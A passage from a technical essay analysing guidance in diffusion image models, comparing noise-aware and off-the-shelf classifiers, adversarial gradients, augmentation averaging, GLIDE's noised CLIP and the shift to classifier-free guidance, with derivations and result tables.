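To interpret these averages, suppose a classifier is as accurate as on clean images up to some step and performs at chance after it. An average of 64.1% then corresponds to clean-image accuracy on the first 53% of the steps, and 26.65% to about 2%, or the 22 least noisy steps of 1,000. At step 22, the image has a weight of 0.997 and the noise a weight of only 0.08. The real decline is surely more gradual, but noise that a person would hardly notice seems to be enough to disable the noise-unaware classifier. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for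 Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but less extreme result on faces, where a noise-unaware classifier fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the noising steps.

### The direction of the gradient

In the guidance update, a longer gradient gives a stronger push. Vaeth and colleagues removed this effect by rescaling every gradient $g$ to a fixed length relative to the step's mean:

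$$\mu' = \mu + s\,\Sigma\,\lVert\mu\rVert\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

The rescaling allows a single guidance scale for all setups and prevents errors in the gradient's size, such as the factor of nearly 1,900 in one dimension, from affecting the outcome. If guidance fails here, the cause is the gradient's direction. A drawback is that the rescaling gives the noise-aware classifier's gradient the same relative length throughout sampling, even at the start, where it should be close to zero.

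The cosine similarity between consecutive guidance terms measures how steady the guidance direction was. It was high and fairly constant throughout sampling with the noise-aware classifier, but close to zero for most of the run with the noise-unaware classifier, as it would be for random directions.

This matters because the effect of guidance accumulates over many steps. A thousand equally long pushes in the same direction move the image 1,000 times the length of one push, but if the pushes are all perpendicular to each other, they move it only $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$ times that length, and in no useful direction.

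### What the samples looked like

Vaeth and colleagues then generated 64 images for each setup, always with "baseball" as the target. They tried two remedies, separately and together. In the first, the classifier receives the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ instead of $x_t$, and the gradient runs back through the denoiser to $x_t$. The second is ADAM, a standard method for stabilizing gradients when training neural networks. It keeps a running average of the gradient, giving the previous average a weight of 0.9 at each step. It divides this by the square root of a much slower running average of the squared gradient.

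Accuracy in the table is the guiding classifier's own verdict, with the number of images in brackets.

| Gradient | FID, noise-unaware | Accuracy, noise-unaware | FID, noise-aware | Accuracy, noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 126.5 | 15.63% (10) | 26.6 | 96.88% (62) |
| Through the predicted clean image | 103.3 | 39.06% (25) | 38.1 | 81.25% (52) |
| With ADAM | 127.5 | 15.63% (10) | 26.6 | 92.19% (59) |
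| With both | 24.3 | 85.94% (55) | 34.5 | 78.13% (50) |

The FID values are uncertain because each was computed from only 64 generated and 64 real images. The gap between 126.5 and 26.6 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 24.3 and 26.6 could be. Vaeth and colleagues mention that the aided noise-unaware classifier reached a lower FID than the unaided noise-aware one, but its accuracy was also lower, with 55 correct images against 62.

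The real images in this comparison are all baseballs, so even a set of perfectly drawn balls of the other three kinds would get a poor FID. The value of 126.5 may therefore be poor only because most of the generated images show the wrong kind of ball, not because guidance damaged them.

Guidance from the unaided noise-unaware classifier failed because the classifier's gradient was uninformative. The gradient steered the whole run, yet at the end the same classifier found no more baseballs than chance would give. A generator that drew the four balls equally often, with no guidance, would produce 16 baseballs in 64 images on average, and 10 or fewer about 5% of the time. The table has no unguided baseline, so the model's true share of baseballs could differ from a quarter, but nothing suggests that guidance raised it. The failure was not exploitation, because that would have raised the classifier's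 score.

The schedule helps to explain why the gradient failed even to fool the classifier. On the simplified reading above, the noise-unaware classifier works properly only in the last 22 steps of sampling. Guidance scales with the step's variance $\Sigma$, which is smallest there, and these 22 steps account for about 0.07% of the variance summed over all 1,000. Guidance is therefore very weak during the steps when the gradient relates to the picture.

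ADAM alone made the noise-unaware classifier's gradients steadier but left the results unchanged, again with 10 baseballs. We should expect this if those gradients were random. Even with purely random inputs, a running average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between consecutive steps. So a high cosine similarity after ADAM is little evidence that the direction is good.

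The predicted clean image alone raised the count to 25, and adding ADAM raised it to 55. Averaging can explain the second increase. If each gradient contains a weak but constant useful part and a large random part, ADAM's running average keeps the useful part and shrinks the random part by a factor of about 4.4. Without the predicted clean image, there was apparently no useful part to keep. The guiding classifier itself counted the 55 baseballs, and an adversarial gradient could also have raised that count, but FID fell from 126.5 to 24.3, so most of the images probably did look like baseballs.

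Using ADAM and the predicted clean image together reduced the noise-aware classifier's result from 62 baseballs to 50. Vaeth and colleagues suspect that the two remedies over-regularised gradients that were already good. The separate results only partly fit this explanation, since ADAM alone reduced the count by 3 and the predicted clean image alone reduced it by 10. Another possible cause is the reverse mismatch, because at high noise the predicted clean image is a blurred average without noise, unlike the noisy images the classifier was trained on.

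The experiment is also limited to one target class and a very simple data set. Vaeth and colleagues chose the guidance scale of 0.04 because it worked best for the unaided noise-aware classifier, which may put the other setups at a disadvantage, but a roughly sixfold difference in image counts is hard to attribute to tuning. The experiment provides good evidence, in this setting, for the weaker conclusion that noise-unaware classifiers give nearly random directions when they receive $x_t$ itself.

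### Why noise makes a scorer smoother

Wang and colleagues note that methods with off-the-shelf classifiers take the gradient from either $x_t$ or the predicted clean image. Using the predicted clean image avoids most of the confusion that GradCheck measured, because the scorer's input is closer to a photograph. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, study methods that do this and find a different problem, in which the score improves but the picture doesn't. They call the cause an adversarial gradient in the preprint and a misaligned gradient in the published paper.

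Their explanation rests on smoothness. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its output by more than $L\cdot d$. A scorer with a small $L$ can't react violently to a tiny change in the picture, which makes it harder to fool. Shen and colleagues start from a loss $\ell(x)$, a number that is low when the picture fits the target, and assume that its size never exceeds some constant $C$. They then average the loss over Gaussian noise added to the picture:

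$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is the weight of the noise at step $t$. Their Proposition 3.2 states that the averaged loss is Lipschitz with the constant

$$L = \frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\frac{C}{\sigma_t}$$

however jagged the original loss was. The proof is short. We can write the average as an integral over all noisy pictures $z$, in which each $\ell(z)$ has a Gaussian weight centred on $x$. Moving $x$ changes only the weights, so the derivative acts on the smooth Gaussian and never on $\ell$. This gives

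$$\nabla\hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big[\ell(x+\sigma_t\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The slope in any unit direction $u$ is therefore at most $C/\sigma_t$ times the average of $|u\cdot\varepsilon|$. Since $u\cdot\varepsilon$ is a standard Gaussian variable, that average is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$.

For example, a loss might jump from 0 to $C$ at a boundary between two kinds of picture. Its gradient is zero on both sides and undefined at the jump, so it gives no guidance anywhere. Averaging turns the jump into a ramp about as wide as $\sigma_t$, with a maximum slope of $0.40\,C/\sigma_t$. This is half the bound, because the proposition allows losses from $-C$ to $C$. A picture near the ramp now has a gradient that points towards the boundary.

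The bound is $0.80\,C$ at $\sigma_t=1$, which is pure noise. It rises to $8.0\,C$ at $\sigma_t=0.1$, around step 28 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, and to $80\,C$ at $\sigma_t=0.01$, the first noising step.

The proposition also bounds how fast the gradient changes, which affects how many steps the sampler needs. The printed constant is $2C/\sigma_t$, but the integrals in the proof come to $2C/\sigma_t^2$. At $\sigma_t=0.1$ these are $20\,C$ and $200\,C$, so as the noise decreases, the guarantee weakens faster than the printed constant implies.

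### How far the smoothness argument goes

Shen and colleagues apply the result to classifiers. They argue that a noise-aware classifier should be smoother than an off-the-shelf one, and less prone to adversarial gradients, because it trains on images with Gaussian noise. This argument has several gaps.

The bound is weakest near the end of sampling and disappears as $\sigma_t$ goes to zero. Ordinary classifier guidance is partly protected there because $\Sigma$ shrinks the guidance term. Other methods weight guidance differently. FreeDoM, for example, guides with off-the-shelf networks through the predicted clean image. According to Shen and colleagues, most of its weights are proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, so they are largest at the end.

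Even at high noise, the bound allows an invisible change in the image to change the loss a lot. At $\sigma_t=1$ the loss could still change by the full amount $C$ if the image moves by a distance of 1.25. A colour image of 256×256 pixels has 196,608 values, so spreading that distance evenly changes each value by about 0.003 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. This is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The proposition therefore can't rule out adversarial gradients at any noise level. It limits how large they can be, but the limit doesn't tighten for larger images, where an invisible change can cover a greater distance.

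A noise-aware classifier also differs from a smoothed clean one. Smoothing adds noise to $x_t$ and averages a clean-image network's outputs on the resulting pictures. A well-trained noise-aware classifier estimates $p(y\mid x_t)$, which averages over the clean pictures that could have produced $x_t$. In the one-dimensional example at $x_t=-0.5$, the correct gradient is 0.106 and the clean classifier's is 200. Smoothing the clean classifier's probability reduces the gradient to about 1.15, which is still eleven times too large.

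The proposition needs a bounded loss, but the usual classification loss, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, has no upper limit, so no finite $C$ exists for it. Without a bound, the benefit of smoothing can be small. In the same example, smoothing this loss reduces the gradient only from 200 to about 138.

The proposition gives an upper bound on the roughness of the smoothed loss but no lower bound for the original. An off-the-shelf classifier might already be smooth, or a noise-aware one might be rough because the network has learned its target imperfectly. Measurements are needed to tell whether the two differ in practice.

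### Pictures made of gradients

Shen and colleagues first compared the gradients by eye. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards a target class, either "cock" or "goldfinch". They used no diffusion model, so the classifier alone shaped the result. The noise-aware classifier received a step number that counted down from 1,000, as it would during sampling.

The result visibly resembled the target bird with the noise-aware classifier, but was not recognisable with ResNet-50, a common image classifier trained on clean photographs. A third, adversarially trained classifier gave the most vivid pictures.

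The comparison is relevant to noisy inputs generally because it starts from a random image, and ResNet-50 was never trained on anything like that. However, it is only visual and covers two classes. The noise-aware classifier also has an advantage besides its training data, because the changing step number leads it from coarse features to fine ones.

### A low loss and no bird

The clearest example of an adversarial gradient comes from a complete sampling run. Shen and colleagues guided a diffusion model trained on ImageNet toward "indigo bird" by applying the clean-trained ResNet-50 to the predicted clean image, and recorded the loss at every step. For comparison, they computed the loss on 100 indigo bird photographs from the training set.

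In a successful run, the loss swung up and down at high noise and then fell quickly to about its level for real photographs. The loss followed the same pattern in a failed run, where the finished image contained no indigo bird, so watching the loss alone would not have revealed the failure.

The paper's Proposition 3.1 helps explain the shape of these curves. It treats guidance as gradient descent on the loss of the predicted clean image. If the loss and the denoiser don't change too abruptly, and the gradient is never small while the loss is still large, each guidance step reduces the loss by at least a certain fraction. The sampler's own step then changes the image and can raise the loss again. The loss swings early on, when the sampler's steps change the image a lot, and falls steadily later, when they change it less. The argument doesn't depend on whether the image shows the right thing,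 and the guarantee is the same for both runs.

In GradCheck, the scorer received $x_t$ directly, and its gradient was too erratic to raise even its own score. When a scorer receives the predicted clean image instead, its gradient does affect the score, which makes both guidance and exploitation of the scorer possible.

In the appendix of the published paper, Shen and colleagues measured how common the problem is. They generated images with different guiding networks and computed the images' loss with both the ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, which is harder to fool. They averaged the values over 1,000 images.

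| Images | Loss, ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided by the ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| Guided by the same network with random augmentation | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Guided by the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Real photographs | 5.91 | 5.93 |

The first group scores as well as real photographs on the guiding network. Its loss under the independent judge is 0.24 higher than that of real photographs, which indicates that the samples exploit the guiding network.

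The size of that gap is hard to judge because the losses are strangely high. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of $\ln 1000\approx 6.91$, and a good classifier should have a far lower loss on real photographs. The numbers would make sense if the loss function received the classifier's probabilities where it expects raw outputs. A perfectly confident correct answer would then give a loss of 5.91, and a confident wrong answer 6.91. In that case, the adversarially trained judge gave the target class an average probability of about 0.74 for images guided by the ordinary network, against 0.98 for real photographs. That would be a clear shortfall, though most of the guided images would still show the right class.

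A more serious gap for this question is that none of the guiding networks in the table is a noise-aware classifier. The table shows that an off-the-shelf classifier gets exploited and an adversarially trained one doesn't. The paper supports the claim that noise-aware training protects against such exploitation only with the smoothness proposition and the gradient pictures.

### Averaging over altered copies

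The smoothness result suggests a remedy that needs no training: add noise to the predicted clean image many times and average the gradients. Shen and colleagues reject this because an image has so many dimensions that a good average would take an impractical number of copies. They use random augmentation instead. At each sampling step the method

1. computes the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$,
2. makes several altered copies of it by shifting, resizing, recolouring or cutting out parts,
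3. computes the loss gradient for each copy and steers with the average.

Averaging over altered copies of an image should favour changes that still lower the loss after a shift or a change of colour over those that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels. The gradient pictures give this some support, since the target's colour and shape emerged when ResNet-50 used ten altered copies.

Shen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, a version of the smoothness proposition for noise of any distribution. But the proposition doesn't apply to the method, because it covers only noise that is added independently of the image's content and has a smooth density over all pixel values. A shift or a cutout changes the image in a way that depends on its content, and there are only a few kinds of such change, which is also why ten copies are enough.

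Augmentation still had a large measured effect. The adversarially trained judge's loss fell from 6.17 to 5.98, closing about four-fifths of the gap to real photographs, while the guiding network's loss stayed at 5.91. If the loss has the form suggested above, the judge's average probability for the target class rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Augmentation adds little time because the guiding network is much smaller than the diffusion model. With CLIP as the guide, one sampling step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 with ten copies and 0.625 with thirty.

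The paper's main experiments are less informative about augmentation because they combine it with a second change, the Polyak step size, which makes the guidance step longer where the gradient is small. Shen and colleagues use it to speed up convergence. They added both changes to FreeDoM and guided a diffusion model of faces with segmentation maps (which mark the regions of a face), sketches, and text. Distance measures how far the result is from the condition.

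| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both changes | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation maps | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketches | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Texts | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

Both measures improved in all three tasks. In a separate test with the same segmentation setting, Shen and colleagues added only the Polyak step size to FreeDoM and reached a distance of 1504, lower than the 1575.7 with both augmentation and the step size. If the two tests are comparable, augmentation made the guiding objective slightly worse. That is plausible, because augmentation rules out some of the ways the sampler could lower the loss. The separate test has no FID results, so it doesn't show whether augmentation improved the images in return.

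The same test compares FreeDoM with PPAP, which trains its guidance network on noisy images. Smoother gradients should allow larger steps, so noise-aware guidance should need fewer steps. With 20 sampling steps, the distance was 2439 for FreeDoM and 2032 for PPAP. With 100 steps, it was 1657 for FreeDoM and 1509 for PPAP. The Polyak step size removed most of the difference at 50 steps and all of it at 100. These results are consistent with the theory, but guidance directly minimises this distance, so a lower value shows faster optimisation and not necessarily a better image.

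Shen and colleagues did not use augmentation in their human motion experiments. In those experiments, a formula computes the loss from the distances between a moving figure, its target and the obstacles, without a neural network, and they saw no obvious adversarial gradients to correct. This fits their view that the weakness comes from what the scoring network has learned.

They don't claim to have removed adversarial gradients, which they think can't disappear entirely without further training, even in noise-aware classifiers. Because the adversarially trained classifier did better than the noise-aware one in the gradient pictures, they expect adversarial training to improve ordinary classifier guidance as well. The 2022 work on robust classifiers had already found such an improvement.

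## Why did GLIDE train CLIP on noisy images, and did it help?

Averaging a scorer's gradient over altered copies of an image was common practice three years before Shen and colleagues analysed it. In 2021 Katherine Crowson, a programmer in the online AI art community, published programs that used the public CLIP to steer a diffusion model towards a caption. EleutherAI's page *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, which links to one of these programs, presents guiding a diffusion model with CLIP as a cheap way to make images from text with pretrained networks. But Nichol and colleagues observed that the technique usually needed image alterations and extra loss terms to produce recognisable pictures.

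For GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model, Nichol and colleagues trained CLIP on noisy images. In theory, the guidance update needs a gradient at the noisy image $x_t$, so a CLIP model that replaces the classifier has to be trained on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier was. The GLIDE team also suspected that Crowson's programs needed so much support because the public CLIP had never learned to recognise the noisy or blurry images that come up during sampling.

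### What the public CLIP received

Vaeth and colleagues found that a noise-unaware classifier gives nearly random directions when it receives $x_t$ itself. Crowson's program did something else. In a copy of its code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and programs, each sampling step goes as follows:

1. Compute the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ from $x_t$ with the denoiser.
2. Blend $\hat x_0$ with $x_t$.
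3. Cut random squares out of the blend (32 by default), shrink them to CLIP's input size and pass them to CLIP.
4. Measure the angle between each square's embedding and the caption's, and average half its square over all the squares.
5. Add penalties for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and for pixel values outside the valid range.
6. Take the gradient of the total with respect to $x_t$, running back through the denoiser, and move against it.

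The blend in step 2 is

$$x_{\text{in}} = \sigma_t\,\hat x_0 + (1-\sigma_t)\,x_t$$

where $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ is again the weight of the noise in $x_t$. By the definition of $\hat x_0$, the noisy image $x_t$ is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0$ plus $\sigma_t$ times the predicted noise. The noise's weight in the blend is therefore $\sigma_t(1-\sigma_t)$, which is never more than 0.25. The table gives values for Ho and colleagues' schedule, which the program also uses.

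| Step | Noise weight in $x_t$ | Share of $\hat x_0$ in the blend | Noise weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 674 | 0.995 | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 165 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 28 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |

During the first half of sampling, the public CLIP received almost exactly the predicted clean image, which is blurry at that stage but has hardly any noise. Noise reached CLIP mainly in the last third, when the image still had more than three times the weight of the noise. Weights & Biases' *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a report on two runs of another version of the program, confirms that the share of the noisy image grows during sampling.

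A noise weight of 0.25 could still matter. On the simplified reading of GradCheck, the noise-unaware classifier stopped working at about 0.08. CLIP is much larger and was trained on far more varied images, so it may tolerate more noise.

The random square crops of an image differ only by small shifts and slight rescaling. CLIP's ViT-B/16 model takes 224×224-pixel images and the diffusion model produces 256×256-pixel images, so every crop is between 224 and 256 pixels wide.

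In *CLIP Guided Diffusion*, a version of the method packaged for other users, Mullis warns that results can be unstable and that some captions need their own weights for the CLIP term and the penalties. He recommends a CLIP weight of 1,000 to 2,000 for most diffusion models but about 5 for the 64×64 one, which has a different noise schedule, and says the reason for the difference in weights is unclear.

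The later program Disco Diffusion, which OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* reproduces, uses the same blend and adds more support for CLIP. By default it gives CLIP 64 views per step, with random flips, rotations, colour changes and a little added noise. Three quarters of the views show the whole frame in the first 400 of 1,000 steps, and afterwards three quarters are close-ups. The program also caps the size of the gradient. It can replace the main denoiser with a smaller one that Crowson trained to clean up the intermediate images for CLIP, whereas Nichol and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by training CLIP on noisy images.

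### Noised CLIP

A noised CLIP model has an image encoder $f(x_t,t)$ that takes the noisy image and the step number. Its caption encoder $g(c)$ and contrastive loss are the same as in the original CLIP. Nichol and colleagues noised the training images with the schedule of GLIDE's base model, the 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model that generates images at 64×64 pixels, so the noised CLIP models also work at 64×64. Their image encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches of 4×4 pixels and processes them as a sequence.

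Training took 390,000 iterations with a batch of about 32,000 image-caption pairs. That is more than 12 billion pairs in total, or over 30 passes through a dataset as large as the 400 million pairs Radford and colleagues used. The GLIDE paper describes three such models, which serve different purposes.

| Noised CLIP model | Training data | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | Half CLIP's data and half DALL-E's, then 30,000 iterations on a broader set | Comparison with classifier-free guidance |
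| ViT-B | CLIP's data | Comparison with Crowson's program |
| ViT-B, filtered | Filtered versions of GLIDE's and CLIP's data | Public release |

CLIP isn't trained to output class probabilities, so it isn't obvious that the gradient of its score is the gradient that guidance needs. Let $S(x_t,c)$ be the score used in the loss, which is the dot product $f(x_t,t)\cdot g(c)$ multiplied by a scaling factor (100 in the public CLIP). Half of the contrastive loss is an ordinary classification loss, in which the network has to pick the true caption for each noisy image out of the $N$ captions in the batch. It gives caption $j$ a probability proportional to $e^{S(x_t,c_j)}$.

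The true caption is a draw from $p(c\mid x_t)$, and the other $N-1$ are draws from $p(c)$, the distribution of captions in general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $j$ is the true one is proportional to $p(c_j\mid x_t)/p(c_j)$. A classification loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, so at the optimum

$$S(x_t,c) = \log\frac{p(c\mid x_t)}{p(c)} + a(x_t)$$

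The term $a(x_t)$ can be any function of the image, because adding the same number to all $N$ scores doesn't change the probabilities. By itself this would ruin guidance, since the gradient of $a$ could point anywhere. The other half of the loss rules this out. It makes the network pick the true image for each caption, and the same reasoning gives

$$S(x_t,c) = \log\frac{p(x_t\mid c)}{p(x_t)} + b(c)$$

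The two fractions are equal by Bayes' rule. Hence $a(x_t)=b(c)$ for every image and every caption, which is possible only if both are the same constant. The caption's overall frequency $p(c)$ doesn't depend on the image either, so

$$\nabla_{x_t} S(x_t,c) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a corgi, and the noisy image raises that chance to one in 10. The score is then $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, up to the constant. Pure noise doesn't change the probability of any caption, so all scores are equal and the gradient is zero, as it should be.

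The result also matches the target for a rating, $\log\mathbb E[e^r\mid x_t]$. If the clean CLIP is at its optimum, it rates a clean image $r(x_0)=\log\big(p(c\mid x_0)/p(c)\big)$, and the target equals $\log\big(p(c\mid x_t)/p(c)\big)$, which is exactly what noised CLIP learns. The preference losses of the recent reward models don't have this property.

A real noised CLIP only approximates the optimum, partly because a dot product of two vectors of limited length can't represent every possible log-ratio. The batch size also limits accuracy. When a caption is about 3 million times as likely for the image as it is in general, its score is about 15, and the loss against 32,767 random captions is already about 0.01. Raising the score to 20 would barely lower the loss, so training does little to make such high scores accurate. These scores occur with detailed captions on nearly clean images,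 so training constrains the gradient least there.

The Bayes argument also doesn't determine what guidance scale Nichol and colleagues should have used. Their guidance formula doesn't show the scaling factor, so we can't translate their scales into multiples of the Bayes gradient. Their denoiser already takes the caption as input, so CLIP guidance counts the caption twice, just as classifier guidance counts the label twice in a class-conditional model.

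### The comparison with Crowson's program

In an appendix, Nichol and colleagues tested their suspicion about the public CLIP. They used the noised ViT-B to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's 64×64 ImageNet model towards a text prompt, with a fixed guidance scale of 15. That model needs a class label, so they gave it a different random label at every step. They then enlarged the image to 256×256 with GLIDE's upsampler, a second diffusion model that adds detail. They compared the results with those of Crowson's program, which guided Dhariwal and Nichol's 256×256 model using the public CLIP with augmentations and extra losses.

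The GLIDE paper judged images guided by noised CLIP to be of equal or higher quality than those guided by unnoised CLIP, although the noised method was much simpler, and concluded that making CLIP noise-aware helps. Its evidence for this comparison is a figure of sample images, with no FID, human ratings or count of how often either method won.

The conclusion is also weaker because the two CLIP models received different images. Noised CLIP received $x_t$, while the public CLIP received the blend, which for much of the run is nearly the predicted clean image. The comparison is therefore between two complete guidance methods. We can't infer from it how the public CLIP would have done on $x_t$, or how noised CLIP compares with a public CLIP given a noise-free input.

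The upsampler gives noised CLIP an advantage. It has 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on GLIDE's large collection of captioned images, and can take the caption as an input. Guidance has to get only 12,288 pixel values right, and the upsampler fills in the rest. Crowson's program has to guide all 196,608 values of a 256×256 image, using a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet.

Other differences could favour either side. A random label at every step pulls the image towards unrelated classes, which probably hurt the samples from noised CLIP. Crowson's program depends on weights that Mullis says may need adjusting for each caption, and Nichol and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted them. A clean test would have used one diffusion model at one resolution and changed only the CLIP model and its input.

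Another experiment in the GLIDE paper provides evidence that the public CLIP's gradients were informative. To reduce misuse, Nichol and colleagues had trained a smaller model, GLIDE (filtered), on data from which they removed pictures of people. When they put this model into Crowson's program, it could produce some face-like shapes and recognisable facial expressions. Its training data contained hardly any faces, so this content must have come largely from CLIP.

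### What the raters preferred

The main experiments compared noised CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance in GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues first ran both methods at a range of guidance scales on captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, and evaluated the images with automatic metrics. Classifier-free guidance gave a better or nearly as good trade-off between quality and variety throughout. At the same FID, however, noised CLIP guidance had a much higher CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its caption.

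Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score, so they used human raters. The raters first compared different scales of each method, and the best were 2.0 for CLIP guidance and 3.0 for classifier-free guidance. They then compared the two methods at these scales with unguided sampling, which also takes the caption as input. The table gives the Elo scores.

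| Method | Photorealism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noised CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Based on the scores, classifier-free guidance would beat noised CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons on photorealism and 62% on caption match. Noised CLIP guidance would beat unguided sampling in about 69% of comparisons on caption match but only 52% on photorealism. If the 1,000 comparisons per question were split equally among the three pairings, each win rate would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. The 52% could therefore be due to chance, but the other win rates are too far from 50% for that.

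So noised CLIP did help compared with no guidance. Independent human judges found the images clearly closer to their captions and about as realistic. Because this gain was real, the guidance wasn't exploitation in the full sense. But the CLIP score overstated the gain, and Nichol and colleagues would have chosen the wrong method if they had relied on it.

The adversarial explanation is plausible, but the ratings don't prove it. The scores came from the public ViT-B/16 and the gradients from the noised ViT-L, so an adversarial pattern would have had to work on both. Adversarial patterns can transfer between networks, and these two are not fully independent, because half of the noised ViT-L's initial training data was the dataset used to train the public CLIP.

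The automatic scores in the guidance-scale sweep also came from 64×64 images, while the raters saw upsampled 256×256 images. The upsampler may have removed patterns that raised the CLIP score, or added flaws that the score doesn't reflect. Another possibility is that CLIP scores an image highly for showing everything the caption mentions, however awkwardly, while people care more about a convincing scene. Computing the CLIP score on the upsampled images, or on slightly shifted and blurred copies, would have helped to separate these explanations.

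We can learn little about noise-aware training as such from this result, because both methods use networks trained on noisy images. CLIP guidance takes its signal from the noised CLIP, and classifier-free guidance takes it from the denoiser. Nichol and colleagues point out that classifier-free guidance lets a model use its own knowledge instead of relying on a separate and sometimes smaller model. The ratings suggest that noise-aware training didn't make CLIP a better guide than the denoiser. We don't know how much worse the public CLIP would have done, because the raters never saw images made with it.

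### After GLIDE

*More Control for Free! Image Synthesis with Semantic Diffusion Guidance* (2021), released in the same month as GLIDE, introduced a less demanding way to adapt CLIP to noise. The method copies the public CLIP's image encoder and trains the copy so that its embedding of a noised image is close to the original encoder's embedding of the same image without noise, and far from those of the other images in the batch. This training needs no captions, only a set of unlabelled images.

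The drawback is a less exact target. The training doesn't use captions, so it doesn't force the score to become $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ plus a constant. If the adapted encoder returned the average embedding of all clean images that could have produced $x_t$, its dot product with a caption would be the average clean score, $\mathbb E[r(x_0)\mid x_t]$. The gradient of that average was far too large in the one-dimensional example. CLIP's scores vary much less sharply than the scores in that example, so the error should be smaller.

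OpenAI released the filtered ViT-B along with GLIDE (filtered). uithub's *glide text2im*, a copy of the code repository, lists a notebook that uses the two together. Before the release, Nichol and colleagues checked whether the new CLIP model made it easier to produce violent images or images of people. On the prompts they tried, it did not significantly improve such images compared with existing public CLIP models. The model's training data excluded such content, so this safety check is only weak evidence of how well noised CLIP guides diffusion in other cases.

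On his page, Mullis now advises users to try GLIDE models instead of his own program because they are much faster and more reliable. Noised CLIP may contribute little to this advantage. GLIDE (filtered) takes the caption as an input and was trained to support classifier-free guidance, and neither is true of the ImageNet models in Crowson's program.

Text-to-image research moved to classifier-free guidance. Adding it to GLIDE took only some extra training, in which Nichol and colleagues replaced 20% of the captions with empty ones. Raters preferred a 300-million-parameter version with classifier-free guidance to the 3.5-billion-parameter model without it, by 52 Elo points on photorealism and 98 on caption match. A noised CLIP needs a separate training run, and in GLIDE it gave worse results than classifier-free guidance.

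In mid-2022, the blog post *Guidance* called classifier-free guidance an essential component of OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, and said it had almost no downside. The Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), states that the model depends critically on classifier-free guidance for text conditioning. Crowson also moved toward this method. A Hugging Face app that runs a later text-to-image model by her and a collaborator uses classifier-free guidance by default. The app offers CLIP guidance as an option, recommended for complex prompts. This option takes five times as many steps, and CLIP receives only the predicted clean image, with no noisy image blended in.

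Most researchers who still wanted to use CLIP for guidance did not retrain it. *UPainting* (2022) gives two objections to a noise-aware CLIP. Training one is expensive and rules out the many existing image-text models, and an image close to pure noise is hard to match with any text. The expense is a serious obstacle. The second objection is weaker, because a well-trained noise-aware CLIP would correctly give almost no guidance at that stage. *UPainting* combines classifier-free guidance with scorers that were not trained on noisy images. *Composite Diffusion* (2023) also argues that training CLIP from scratch on noisy images may not be practical, and applies the public CLIP to the predicted clean image.

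A CLIP model trained on noisy pixel images can't guide a generator that runs on latents, but the public CLIP is easier to adapt. Code on Hugging Face for guiding Stable Diffusion with CLIP predicts the clean latent and, for some samplers, blends it with the noisy latent using Crowson's formula. It then decodes the result to pixels with the VAE and passes the image to CLIP.

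## Can a clean-image scorer judge a predicted clean image instead?

A scorer trained on clean images gives nearly random directions when it receives $x_t$, so most methods for off-the-shelf scorers give it the predicted clean image instead. At each sampling step they

1. run the denoiser on $x_t$ and compute $\hat x_0$ from its output,
2. pass $\hat x_0$ to the scorer, which returns a rating or the log-probability of the target,
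3. differentiate that number with respect to $x_t$, going back through the scorer and then through the denoiser,
4. add a multiple of the result to the denoising step, as in ordinary guidance.

The third step changes the scorer's gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the rating $r$ at $\hat x_0$. The chain rule multiplies $g$ by the derivative of $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$, which for an ideal denoiser gives

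$$\nabla_{x_t}\, r(\hat x_0) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t)\; g$$

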